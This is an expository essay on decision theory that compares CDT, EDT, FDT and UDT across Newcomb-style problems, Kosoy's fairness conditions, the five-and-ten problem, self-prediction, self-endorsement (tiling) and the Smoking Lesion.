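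Suppose instead that Newcomb's problem follows the mind reader's payment, and that the agent knows about both. If the mind reader makes no mistakes, two-boxers now average $1,000,000 + $11,000 = $1,011,000, and one-boxers average $990,000. An FDT agent who considers both the payment and Newcomb's problem will take both boxes and do as well as a CDT agent. The original payment was unfair because it rewarded a choice that the agent had good reason not to make when facing Newcomb's problem.

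Schwarz doubts that anyone has stated the fairness condition neutrally. Yudkowsky and Soares require the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem, but the theories differ on what counts as dependence. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz accepts that on one reading FDT agents get more utility in the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

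Part of this difficulty disappears if we test for fairness without using the word "depends". Take two procedures that make the same choice at every decision-point, put each into the problem, and compare their average payouts. If the averages differ, the problem is rewarding or punishing something other than choices. Supporters of all three theories can run this test and get the same answer, and Newcomb's problem passes it without Nozick's footnote. Any problem that fits Demski's definition of a decision problem also passes, because the definition forbids the problem to inspect a procedure's inner workings. But the test can't answer Schwarz's objection to claims that FDT wins, because a defender of CDT can accept that a problem gives the same payout for the same choices and still deny that average payouts measure rationality.

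### Payoffs that depend on situations that never arise

At a 2025 conference on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, Vanessa Kosoy presented a formal framework with three more exact conditions. She uses them to find where her own theory, disambiguative decision theory, agrees with FDT. A problem in her framework maps a policy to probabilities, so its payoffs can't depend on the algorithm that produces the policy. The conditions restrict how payoffs may depend on different parts of the policy.

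A history is a complete account of what happens, including everything the agent observes and does. For each policy π, let C(π) be the set of histories in which the agent always acts as π prescribes. Let P(A; π) be the probability that the actual history falls in the set A if the agent follows π. Since an agent who follows π acts as π prescribes, P(C(π); π) = 1. For any two policies π and ρ, the conditions are as follows.

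- A problem is formally causal if P(A; π) = P(A; ρ) whenever every history in A belongs to both C(π) and C(ρ). If two policies would act alike throughout some history, that history is equally probable under both.
- A problem is pseudocausal if P(C(ρ); π) = 1 implies that π and ρ give every set of histories the same probability. Suppose an agent following π is certain never to do anything that ρ would forbid. Then switching to ρ makes no difference, so outcomes can't depend on choices in situations of probability zero.
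- A problem is stable if it has a best policy π\* such that P(C(π\*); ρ) = 1 implies that ρ is also a best policy. In other words, a worse policy can't always produce behaviour that π\* would have produced in the same circumstances.

Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal. If an agent following π is certain to act as ρ would, all the probability under π falls on histories that fit both policies. Formal causality gives each of those histories the same probability under ρ as under π, so their probabilities under ρ also sum to 1, leaving none for other histories.

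Every pseudocausal problem is stable, although Kosoy writes the converse. Take a pseudocausal problem with a best policy π\*, and suppose ρ always produces behaviour that fits π\*. By pseudocausality, ρ and π\* have the same results, so ρ is also a best policy and the problem is stable. Kosoy herself introduces stability as the weaker condition and gives an example of a stable problem that is not pseudocausal.

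Newcomb's problem is formally causal, even though CDT's critics use it against CDT. The agent has one decision-point and two possible policies, so no history fits both policies and the condition holds trivially. "Formally causal" describes how the probabilities fit together, and doesn't mean that the act physically causes the box to be full. Kosoy shows that EDT and FDT agree on formally causal problems of this kind. CDT still recommends two-boxing, because it evaluates each act while holding the contents of the box fixed.

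Counterfactual mugging is not formally causal. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and explains the rules. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $100, since paying now brings nothing. But before the toss, if the predictor is infallible, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing.

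When the coin lands tails, an agent with either policy does nothing, yet one receives $10,000 and the other doesn't. Histories that fit both policies therefore have different probabilities under each policy, so formal causality fails. The problem is still pseudocausal, because the coin lands heads half the time under either policy, and the agent's action then shows which policy it has. The problem is not decision-determined by Yudkowsky's 2010 test, because on tails the agent never faces the request that determines its payoff.

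### Variants of the transparent boxes

Kocurek and Schwarz both give the usual description of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills the million-dollar box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. This description is incomplete because the agent's choice may depend on what it sees. Suppose an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box. If the predictor expects it to take one box, she fills the million-dollar box and the agent takes both. If she expects it to take both, she leaves that box empty and the agent takes one, so she can't forecast correctly. If an agent would instead take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing an empty box, either forecast would come true.

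We can remove the ambiguity by saying which choice the predictor forecasts. In the full-box variant, which the earlier discussion of these boxes used, she asks what the agent would do on seeing the million. In the empty-box variant, she asks what it would do on seeing an empty box. With an infallible predictor the payoffs are:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Full-box variant | Empty-box variant |
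|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy simplifies both variants by assuming that the agent takes both boxes in the situation the predictor doesn't ask about. This assumption is reasonable because taking both boxes there never lowers the agent's payoff. The agent then has two policies left in each variant, and neither variant is pseudocausal.

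In the empty-box variant, an agent who would take just the one box on seeing it empty always finds it full and takes both. An agent whose policy is to take both in every case would also take both on seeing the million, but never sees it. The two policies differ only when the box is empty, which has probability zero for the agent who does better. The problem is still stable, because the inferior agent always finds the box empty and takes both, while the best policy would take only one.

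In the full-box variant, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the agent sees the million. An agent who would take both never sees the million. It finds an empty box and takes both, but the best policy also takes both when the box is empty. The agent therefore gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 without ever departing from the best policy, so the problem is not even stable. EDT also has no well-defined recommendation for an agent certain it will take both, because that agent gives seeing a full box probability zero and can't condition on it.

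A little noise changes the classification. Suppose that, in the full-box variant, the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even for agents who would take both. These agents now average $11,000, as discussed earlier. The problem is now pseudocausal because they sometimes see the million and take both boxes, which the best policy rules out. EDT now clearly recommends taking both boxes on seeing the million.

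The noise can be far smaller. If the predictor fills the box by mistake once in a million times, two-boxers average $1,001 instead of $1,000, and the problem is still pseudocausal.

| Problem | Formally causal | Pseudocausal | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | no | yes | yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box variant | no | no | yes |
| Transparent boxes, full-box variant | no | no | no |
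| Full-box variant with noise | no | yes | yes |

Kosoy defends pseudocausality by arguing that no real agent is completely certain which problem it is in. An agent that observes something its description of the problem rules out should conclude that it is in a different problem. This is a good reason to distrust results that rely on an infallible predictor. But it does little to defend CDT and EDT, because any realistic predictor makes mistakes, and agents who follow either theory still average about $11,000 when the error rate is 1%.

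But the amount of noise matters for a learning agent. Kosoy proves that her theory agrees with FDT in a stable problem after enough repetitions, and notes that problems closer to being unstable need more repetitions. A two-boxer sees the million about once in a hundred rounds at 1% noise, and about once in a million rounds at the lower rate.

Another of Kosoy's examples passes the pseudocausal test and involves no opponent, fine or bribe, yet CDT and EDT agents may still do worse than they could. A predictor tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and offers three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always presses A gets $4. But a CDT or EDT agent will press A only if it is at least 75% confident that it would have pressed A after the other result,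 and if it thinks it would have been equally likely to press any of the three, it presses C. The payoffs don't depend on how the agent reasons, so its lower payout results from how it coordinates its choices.

### Procreation

Schwarz offers a case in which FDT's followers seem to do worse without anyone trying to punish them. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he values existing very highly, even if he is miserable. So FDT recommends having the child. CDT recommends against it, since nothing he does now can affect whether his father had him.

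Suppose a man values a life without children at 100, a life with them at 40 and never existing at 0. If his father had decided against children, there would still have been a 10% chance of his being born by accident. Under FDT, having a child is worth 40 and not having one is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. CDT takes his existence as given and compares 40 with 100, so it recommends not having a child. With these utilities, FDT recommends having the child as long as the chance of an accidental birth is below 40%.

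The problem mentions FDT by name, much as the button game mentions Fiona. The father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. A son who follows CDT is therefore born because his father followed FDT, and then gets 100 by remaining childless, while a son who follows FDT gets 40. If we instead require father and son to follow the same theory, the CDT father decides against children, and his son is born only 10% of the time. The averages are then 10 for CDT and 40 for FDT.

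In a later comment, Schwarz writes that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. FDT agents do better on average, by 40 to 10, but only if we count people who never exist and give them a utility of zero. Among sons who do exist, CDT agents do better, by 100 to 40. Rewriting the problem removes the special treatment of FDT, but we still have to decide whether the average should include people who never exist.

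A commenter on Schwarz's essay argues that the case is impossible. If the father faced the same choice, he too had a father who followed FDT, and so did every earlier ancestor. But the line has to begin somewhere, and its first member had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz answers that he never intended the people in his examples to be perfectly predictable. Allowing for mistakes doesn't fully restore the case. If a man knows that his father had him by accident, his own choice is no longer linked to his father's in the required way, and FDT tells him not to have children. The case works best if nobody knows which generation he belongs to, so that each man in the line decides on the same evidence.

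### When people care how others reason

Some critics object to the fairness condition because people respond to how others reason. We may trust a friend who helps out of affection more than one who helps because he expects a favour in return, even if both have helped us equally often. On this view, the problems the condition excludes are a normal part of life, and it is misleading to call them unfair.

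Much of this behaviour is compatible with fairness once we consider whole policies. The calculating friend would stop helping if we could no longer return the favour, but the affectionate one would not. They have acted the same way so far, but their policies differ, so a fair problem may treat them differently. Similarly, a rock with "cooperate" painted on it and a player who cooperates only with cooperators both cooperate with a cooperator, but only the rock cooperates with a defector. A problem may therefore distinguish them without depending on their reasoning.

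Programs that read each other's code make the boundary clearer. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes two that play the prisoner's dilemma. One, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, cooperates only if its opponent has identical source code. The other, from Vladimir Slepnev, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Given enough time to search for proofs, it cooperates with itself and can also cooperate with programs written differently.

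Tennenholtz's program is an unfair opponent. If we add a line to its code that has no effect on what it does, the original will defect against the altered copy. Slepnev's program mostly responds to behaviour, though how an opponent is written may affect whether it finds a proof in time. Altair points out that Slepnev's program cooperates with players who always cooperate, even though it could do better by defecting against them.

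People are between these extremes. Derek Parfit described a traveller who is stranded in the desert and can only be rescued by a passing driver. The driver will help if he expects a reward when they reach town, but by then the traveller will have no selfish reason to pay. If the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100, a selfish driver will stop whenever he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. He only needs to care whether the traveller will pay, not how the traveller reasons.

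The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker has to judge from the traveller's face and voice whether he will pay after being rescued. Suppose two travellers would both pay, but drivers rescue the one with the honest face 95% of the time and the one who stammers 60%. The 35-percentage-point difference has nothing to do with their policies. Yudkowsky concedes that the real situation is not purely decision-determined, because some people blush more readily than others and some wrongly believe that they will keep their promises. We can still use it to compare decision procedures by giving every agent the same face and the same driver. If following a certain theory makes people stammer, someone designing an agent for that desert should count the stammer as a disadvantage of the theory, but it is not evidence that the theory chooses badly.

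## Minimum conditions on the procedure: coherence, options and self-endorsement

A fair problem is useless for comparing decision theories if the procedure tested on it is defective. Philosophers and agent-foundations researchers have proposed that a procedure should meet five conditions. It should have coherent credences and preferences, have a definite set of options, assign a value to each option, have credences about its own choice, and not prefer to replace itself with a different procedure.

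### Coherent credences and preferences

An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. An agent in Newcomb's problem has incoherent credences if it is 60% confident that the closed box is full and also 60% confident that it is empty. It will think $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the box is full, and also for one that pays $100 if the box is empty. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Preferences can be incoherent too. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. Agents like these lose money whichever decision theory they use, so we can't blame their losses on CDT, EDT or FDT.

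Two standard frameworks make coherence exact. In Leonard Savage's, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, it chooses as if it had probabilities for states and utilities for outcomes, and maximised

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

In Richard Jeffrey's framework, for which Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. The agent has a probability and a desirability for each of them, and its options are the propositions it can make true. The desirability of an act is an average over the detailed ways w in which it could come true:

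V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w)

Jeffrey's formula is the one EDT uses. Savage's looks like CDT's, because the probability of a state stays the same whichever act we consider. But its answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the states are chosen. If they are "full" and "empty", the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as it is under EDT. A defender of CDT will object that these are not proper states, because the agent's act affects whether the prediction is right. But this objection adds a causal requirement to Savage's framework, and someone can satisfy all his axioms without accepting it.

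Some writers think the usual axioms demand too much. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* disputes the independence axiom, which requires anyone who prefers X to Y to prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, with the rest of the gamble unchanged. Someone who prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, violates the axiom, because the second pair offers a 25% chance of each option in the first. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. The essay argues that rejecting the axiom does not by itself make this person inconsistent. Since CDT, EDT and FDT all maximise expected utility, their preferences depart from all three theories equally.

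No real agent has enough computing power to be fully coherent, because coherent credences give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also point out that Dutch-book arguments assume a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent. Someone who hasn't worked out the millionth digit of pi can lose money to a bookmaker who has, without being foolish. The paper adopts a weaker standard from a framework called logical induction, which requires only that an agent be hard to exploit, given how much computation the exploitation would take.

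Almost everyone in the debate about Newcomb's problem idealises agents as having coherent credences. Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people who lack self-knowledge, but on Demski's reading in *coherent care*, he still expected their credences to satisfy the coherence axioms.

### Options the agent can carry out

An agent needs a set of possible acts, and it must be true of each that the agent would perform it if its procedure returned it. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues that decision theory relies on a distinction between possible options and rational ones. If only one option were possible, advice to take it would be trivial, and advice to take any other would violate the principle that "ought" implies "can".

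When Alice chooses an apple and Bob chooses a banana, we normally say that they had the same menu of options and different preferences. But if each could only have chosen the fruit they did, List argues, it is hard to explain how they faced the same choice. Likewise, a CDT agent and an FDT agent face the same problem only if they have the same menu.

A critic can make a theory look bad by changing which options the agent has. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent does as well as an FDT agent if it can commit itself in advance, and far worse if it can't. If we don't specify whether it can, the reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to the theory and how much to the available options.

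A description should also include or exclude the option of tossing a coin to decide. Joyce (2009) notes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that a person can often ignore the coin once it has landed. For such a person, "toss the coin and act on the result" isn't an option in the required sense, because choosing it doesn't guarantee that the person will do it.

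People disagree more about acts that the problem's description rules out. If an infallible predictor has filled the transparent box because the agent would leave the $1,000, taking both boxes would contradict the description. A reader's comment under *coherent care* concludes that taking both should not count as an available act. In a footnote to the essay, Demski in effect replies that a procedure can always return any act on its menu, though the problem as described may then never happen to that procedure. Demski's rule has the advantage that the menu stays fixed when we swap one procedure for another.

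### A value for every option

EDT values an act by the probabilities of outcomes given that act, and the usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the act. If A is an act that the agent is certain it won't perform, and B is any outcome, then P(A) = 0 and P(B and A) = 0, so

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

and the act has no value. The agent can't even judge that it would be a bad idea.

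An ideal reasoner easily runs into this trouble. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that if an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth and knows its own source code, it should also know what it will do, so all its other options have probability zero.

CDT and FDT don't need this division, because they intervene to set the value of the act or the decision function, however improbable that value is. But the agent then needs a model of what would follow from the intervention. An FDT agent's model must cover cases in which a computation returns something it provably doesn't return, and Demski and Garrabrant note that most accounts of "what if" reasoning don't allow for logical impossibilities.

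A critic can easily use this gap to build a strawman, because an EDT procedure that skips acts of probability zero will do whatever it starts out certain it will do. In *coherent care*, Demski considers three ways a defender of EDT could respond.

One response is to accept the procedure that skips such acts. Demski considers its behaviour a real defect, because something similar can happen to a learning agent. An unlucky prior may lead the agent to think that a harmless act is catastrophic, and since it never tries the act, it never finds out otherwise.

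A defender can also let the agent keep some credence in acts it will never perform, and require only its other credences, including those conditional on its acts, to match the facts. But if the agent never performs an act, its own behaviour provides no frequencies for the act's results, so they have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from agents who do perform it.

The remaining repair gives the agent a "trembling hand", so that it performs every act with at least a tiny probability. All the values are then defined, but in Newcomb's problem they depend on whether the predictor can foresee a tremble, such as when an EDT agent who has settled on two-boxing takes one box by accident.

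- **The predictor foresees trembles.** The closed box is full in 99% of the cases in which the agent takes one box. One box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000, so the agent should change its mind.
- **The predictor forecasts only the settled choice.** The closed box is full in 1% of cases, whichever act the agent ends up performing. One box is worth $10,000 and two are worth $11,000, so the agent should stay as it is.

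If the predictor can't foresee trembles, an agent that has settled on one-boxing has a reason to switch, since one-boxing is worth $990,000 to it and two-boxing is worth $991,000. EDT then recommends two-boxing, as CDT does, so this seemingly technical repair reverses EDT's best-known verdict.

Demski and Garrabrant find the same problem in epsilon-exploration, in which a learning agent takes each act with some small probability and learns from what happens. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

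Being unsure what one will do isn't enough either. Suppose the left path leads to $5 and the right path to $10, and an EDT agent is confident that it will go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If the damage would cost it $1,000, the agent values going right at $10 − $1,000 = −$990. It therefore always goes left, and never learns that it could have gone right undamaged and collected $10.

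### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant show that a reasonable-looking program can take the $5. The program has access to its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

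We might expect it to find no such proof. But consider the statement S: "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. With enough time, the program finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, since the program gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
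4. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S is provable, and a program that searches for long enough takes the $5.

The proof is valid, but Demski and Garrabrant call it spurious because the program takes the $5 based on a statement about the $10 that is true only because the program takes the $5. A longer search doesn't help, because the error appears only when the search is long enough to find the proof.

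The program treats the two bills differently, because it takes the $10 by default and needs a proof to take the $5. We could instead have it look for any proof of what each act leads to, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. It then takes the $10 in this simple case. But if we replace its surroundings with equivalent ones that are harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the program may find the spurious one first. Making the program only 95% certain that it is in this problem doesn't help much, since the same reasoning can still work within that 95%.

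The $5 should not count as a failure of FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares never proposed this program, and their formula uses a graph of dependences instead of a search for proofs. But on one defence of FDT, the consequences of an act are whatever follows logically from the supposition that the program returns it. The example is a serious obstacle to that defence, because if the program does not in fact return the act, everything follows from the supposition that it does.

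People have no trouble taking the $10 over the $5. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd thoughts about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but these do no harm because they count against the worse bill. The problem also looks easy to whoever invents it, since an outsider can replace one agent with another and see what happens, but an agent inside the problem can't view itself this way. When we compare average payouts, we can take the outsider's view for granted, but the procedure still has to value its options from inside the problem.

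### Credences about one's own choice

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem faces a 99% accurate predictor and is 10% confident that it will take one box. Its credence that the closed box is full should be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.8%. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have the 10% credence while it is still making up its mind. Wolfgang Spohn proposed in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration, and Isaac Levi defended the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

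Part of Levi's case in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) is that an agent who is absolutely certain of a proposition no longer treats its negation as a serious possibility. So an agent who is certain that it will take both boxes has nothing left to decide. Levi distinguishes such certainty from assigning probability 1. If we toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but we need not rule out that it won't. By analogy, an act with probability zero could still be an option.

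A common argument for the more general claim starts from bets. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee is about to order, and we offer her a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks coffee. She could pay $9 for it and order coffee, because the $1 profit would outweigh her slight preference for tea. The price she will pay reflects what she can bring about, not how likely she thought coffee was before the offer. So if credences are simply betting prices, she has no credences about her own order.

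In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), Joyce replied that Levi's arguments rely on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that any plausible account of human freedom has to let agents form beliefs about their acts as they deliberate. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argued that these beliefs are so closely tied to the immediate causes of acting that a deliberating agent can create evidence about what she will do, and that this evidence can outweigh whatever correlations held beforehand.

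In his 2009 talk, Joyce uses a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which such credences are harmless. At each step, the agent multiplies its credence in each act by that act's expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of its acts, weighted by its current credences. If the agent starts with a credence of 50% in taking each of the $5 and $10 bills, the average is $7.50, so its credence in taking the $10 rises to 0.5 × 10/7.5 = 66.7%. It then rises to 80%, to 88.9%, and after ten steps to about 99.9%. The credence in taking the $5 shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agent can assign a value to taking either bill at every step.

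Joyce adds two conditions that an agent's expected utilities must meet before the agent acts on them. They must reflect all the available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause, and they must be consistent with confidence that it will do what maximises expected utility. In most problems, the agent's credences about its own acts don't affect whether these conditions are met, but they do in unstable cases, where leaning towards an act is evidence that it will turn out badly. By Joyce's standard, an agent that acts on its first impression in such a case does not fairly represent CDT.

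Self-prediction has a limit. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who tries to falsify any prediction he sees about himself. Either the prediction is wrong or he fails to defy it, even when he made the prediction himself. One exploration rule that Demski and Garrabrant suggest deliberately makes an agent a mild version of Bob, since the agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

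Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently from Levi. They think Joyce is committed to a version of the thesis he attacks. If a deliberating agent answers the question "What will I do?" by deciding what to do, her answer expresses an intention, and we can choose whether to call that a prediction.

The dispute affects the theories unequally. In Jeffrey's framework, acts are propositions and so have probabilities. If Levi is right, EDT's defenders would have to get their conditional probabilities in some other way. Lewis's version of CDT uses only credences about how outcomes depend causally on acts. The dispute doesn't affect Newcomb's problem if we state the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice. EDT then needs only the probability that the box is full given one-boxing (99%) and given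 two-boxing (1%), and CDT recommends two-boxing whether the agent's credence that the box is full is 10.8% or anything else.

### Would the agent keep its own procedure?

A procedure endorses itself if an agent who follows it would keep it unchanged when given the chance to rewrite it. Demski and colleagues call this "tiling", since the procedure repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. They propose it as a condition of rationality because a theory that recommends switching to another theory seems inconsistent.

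CDT fails the self-endorsement condition in Newcomb's problem. Becoming a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast would cause a favourable forecast, so a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000, the difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' average winnings, to rewrite itself. It would pay nothing to do so for a predictor that had already examined it. If it could choose its new procedure freely, it would choose to one-box when the predictor examines it after the rewrite and two-box when the predictor examined it before. EDT endorses itself in the ordinary version of the problem, but before the transparent version an EDT agent would also pay to commit itself to one-boxing.

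UDT should do better, since its followers already do what they would have committed themselves to do. Demski and colleagues try to prove this for both of Wei Dai's versions of the theory. They represent a policy as a list of responses to observations, and a self-modification as an act that overwrites some of those responses. For each such act, there is another that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot pretends to solder its own circuits.

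A UDT 1.1 agent chooses the whole policy that its prior ranks highest. It never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Under that assumption, any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it and does equally well. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every response in advance, and the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made.

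In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, which can cause coordination failures. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and is told to press again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If q is the agent's credence that its other press is green, green is worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below one third. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself. To exclude cases like this, the theorem for UDT 1.0 needs more assumptions:

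- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it and having that response anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts this will lead to.
- The agent is certain that the best response to an observation, taken alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses to that observation and another.
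- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever my maximisation selects" as from the act that is actually best.

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, summarizes the theorem's requirements as a coherent prior and logical omniscience, and tries to replace the last assumption with one that allows a shortfall, provided it disappears on average as the agent learns.

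Logical omniscience is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proof. An agent who knows every logical truth, its own prior and its own procedure could deduce which act it will choose. It would then assign probability zero to its other acts, but UDT 1.0 has to condition on them. So the theorem describes an agent who reasons perfectly about its own procedure but doesn't deduce what it will do, and nobody has shown that a realistic agent could meet that description.

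A defender of CDT can also reject the condition. When a CDT agent pays to become a one-boxer, it is following CDT, since the rewrite causes the million to be there. MacAskill's global CDT already allows that the best disposition may lead to wrong acts. If rationality applies to each moment separately, as Hedden thinks, an earlier self's wish to control a later one shows only that they want different things. Demski acknowledges in *Seeking Collaborators* that tiling is a severe requirement, and that it eliminates bad theories only if we are already convinced that this kind of consistency matters.

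Whether a theory passes the self-endorsement condition also depends on which problems we allow. If someone offers $1,000,000 to any agent who deletes its UDT code, a UDT agent will delete it, which is why the theorems assume fairness. Yudkowsky argues that no agent outperforms a CDT agent in problems in which payoffs depend on acts already performed. This suggests that if we allowed only those problems, a CDT agent would have no reason to change either. CDT fails only once we admit predictors, and the theories disagree partly about whether to admit them. This objection seems right to the extent that self-endorsement is supposed to be a neutral condition. It has less force against an engineer, who has to care whether a machine will rewrite itself.

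Self-endorsement doesn't guarantee good results in the actual world. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that a UDT agent's prior never stops influencing its choices, so the agent keeps accepting losses for the sake of possibilities that its evidence has excluded. How far it does so depends on the predictor. In a variant of counterfactual mugging that Demski and colleagues discuss, the agent is asked to pay $10 if a coin lands heads, and receives $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of heads is below 10/11.

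Suppose the agent sees ten heads in a row, which raises the probability of another head to 11/12. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after these ten tosses, a UDT agent refuses to pay, as would any agent that learned from the tosses. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, a UDT agent pays and treats the coin as fair despite the evidence. Paying is the better policy according to the agent's prior, but someone who cares only about the world where the ten heads came up will regret having built such an agent.

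### Which conditions a comparison may impose

We can disqualify an agent for failing a condition only if defenders of every theory under test accept that condition.

| Condition | Is it neutral between the theories? | What a fair test should do |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent credences and preferences | Yes, since CDT, EDT and FDT all maximise expected utility | Give every agent coherent credences |
| Definite options | Yes | Give every agent the same menu, and say whether it includes binding oneself or tossing a coin |
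| A value for every option | Yes, but the way we meet it may not be, since a trembling hand can reverse EDT's verdict | State the repair, and whether predictors foresee trembles |
| Credences about one's own choice | No, since Jeffrey's form of EDT includes them and Lewis's sum for CDT does not | Prefer problems in which no verdict depends on them |
| Self-endorsement | No, since it favours updateless theories once the problems include predictors | Report it separately from the payouts, and don't disqualify an agent for failing it |

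## Checking that the agent's beliefs match the problem it is in

An agent can have coherent credences and still be wrong about the problem it is in. Its own choice can even make it wrong, if the problem's description includes statistics that stop being true once the agent acts on them. A problem is calibrated for a decision procedure if the beliefs of an agent using that procedure match the frequencies that result when the agent faces the problem. Requiring calibration rules out cases where an agent does badly only because someone has misdescribed its situation to it.

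### Smoking Lesion

In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* describes a version in which nobody can test for the lesion. Philosophers use the problem to argue against EDT, which seems to tell people to give up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion.

Suppose 200 people in every 1,000 have the lesion, all of them get cancer, and nobody else does. Of the 200, 160 smoke. Of the other 800, 80 smoke. So 160 of the 240 smokers have the lesion (66.7%), compared with 40 of the 760 non-smokers (5.3%). If smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 100, an EDT agent who applies these figures to itself gets

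- Smoke: 1 − 0.667 × 100 = −65.7
- Refrain: −0.053 × 100 = −5.3

and refrains. A CDT agent holds its credence in the lesion fixed. At 20%, smoking is worth −19 and refraining −20, so it smokes.

If all 1,000 people follow CDT, they all smoke, including the 800 without the lesion, so only 20% of the smokers have the lesion instead of the original 66.7%. If they all follow EDT and trust the original figures, none of them smokes, and 20% of the non-smokers have the lesion instead of 5.3%. They each expected −5.3 but average −20, 1 less than they would have got by smoking.

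If the statistics describe the general population, most of whom follow no decision theory, then a follower of CDT who knows what she will do also knows that the statistics don't apply to people like her. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* raises the same objection for EDT. It calls the problem ill-posed because EDT agents who believe the set-up aren't inclined to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion.

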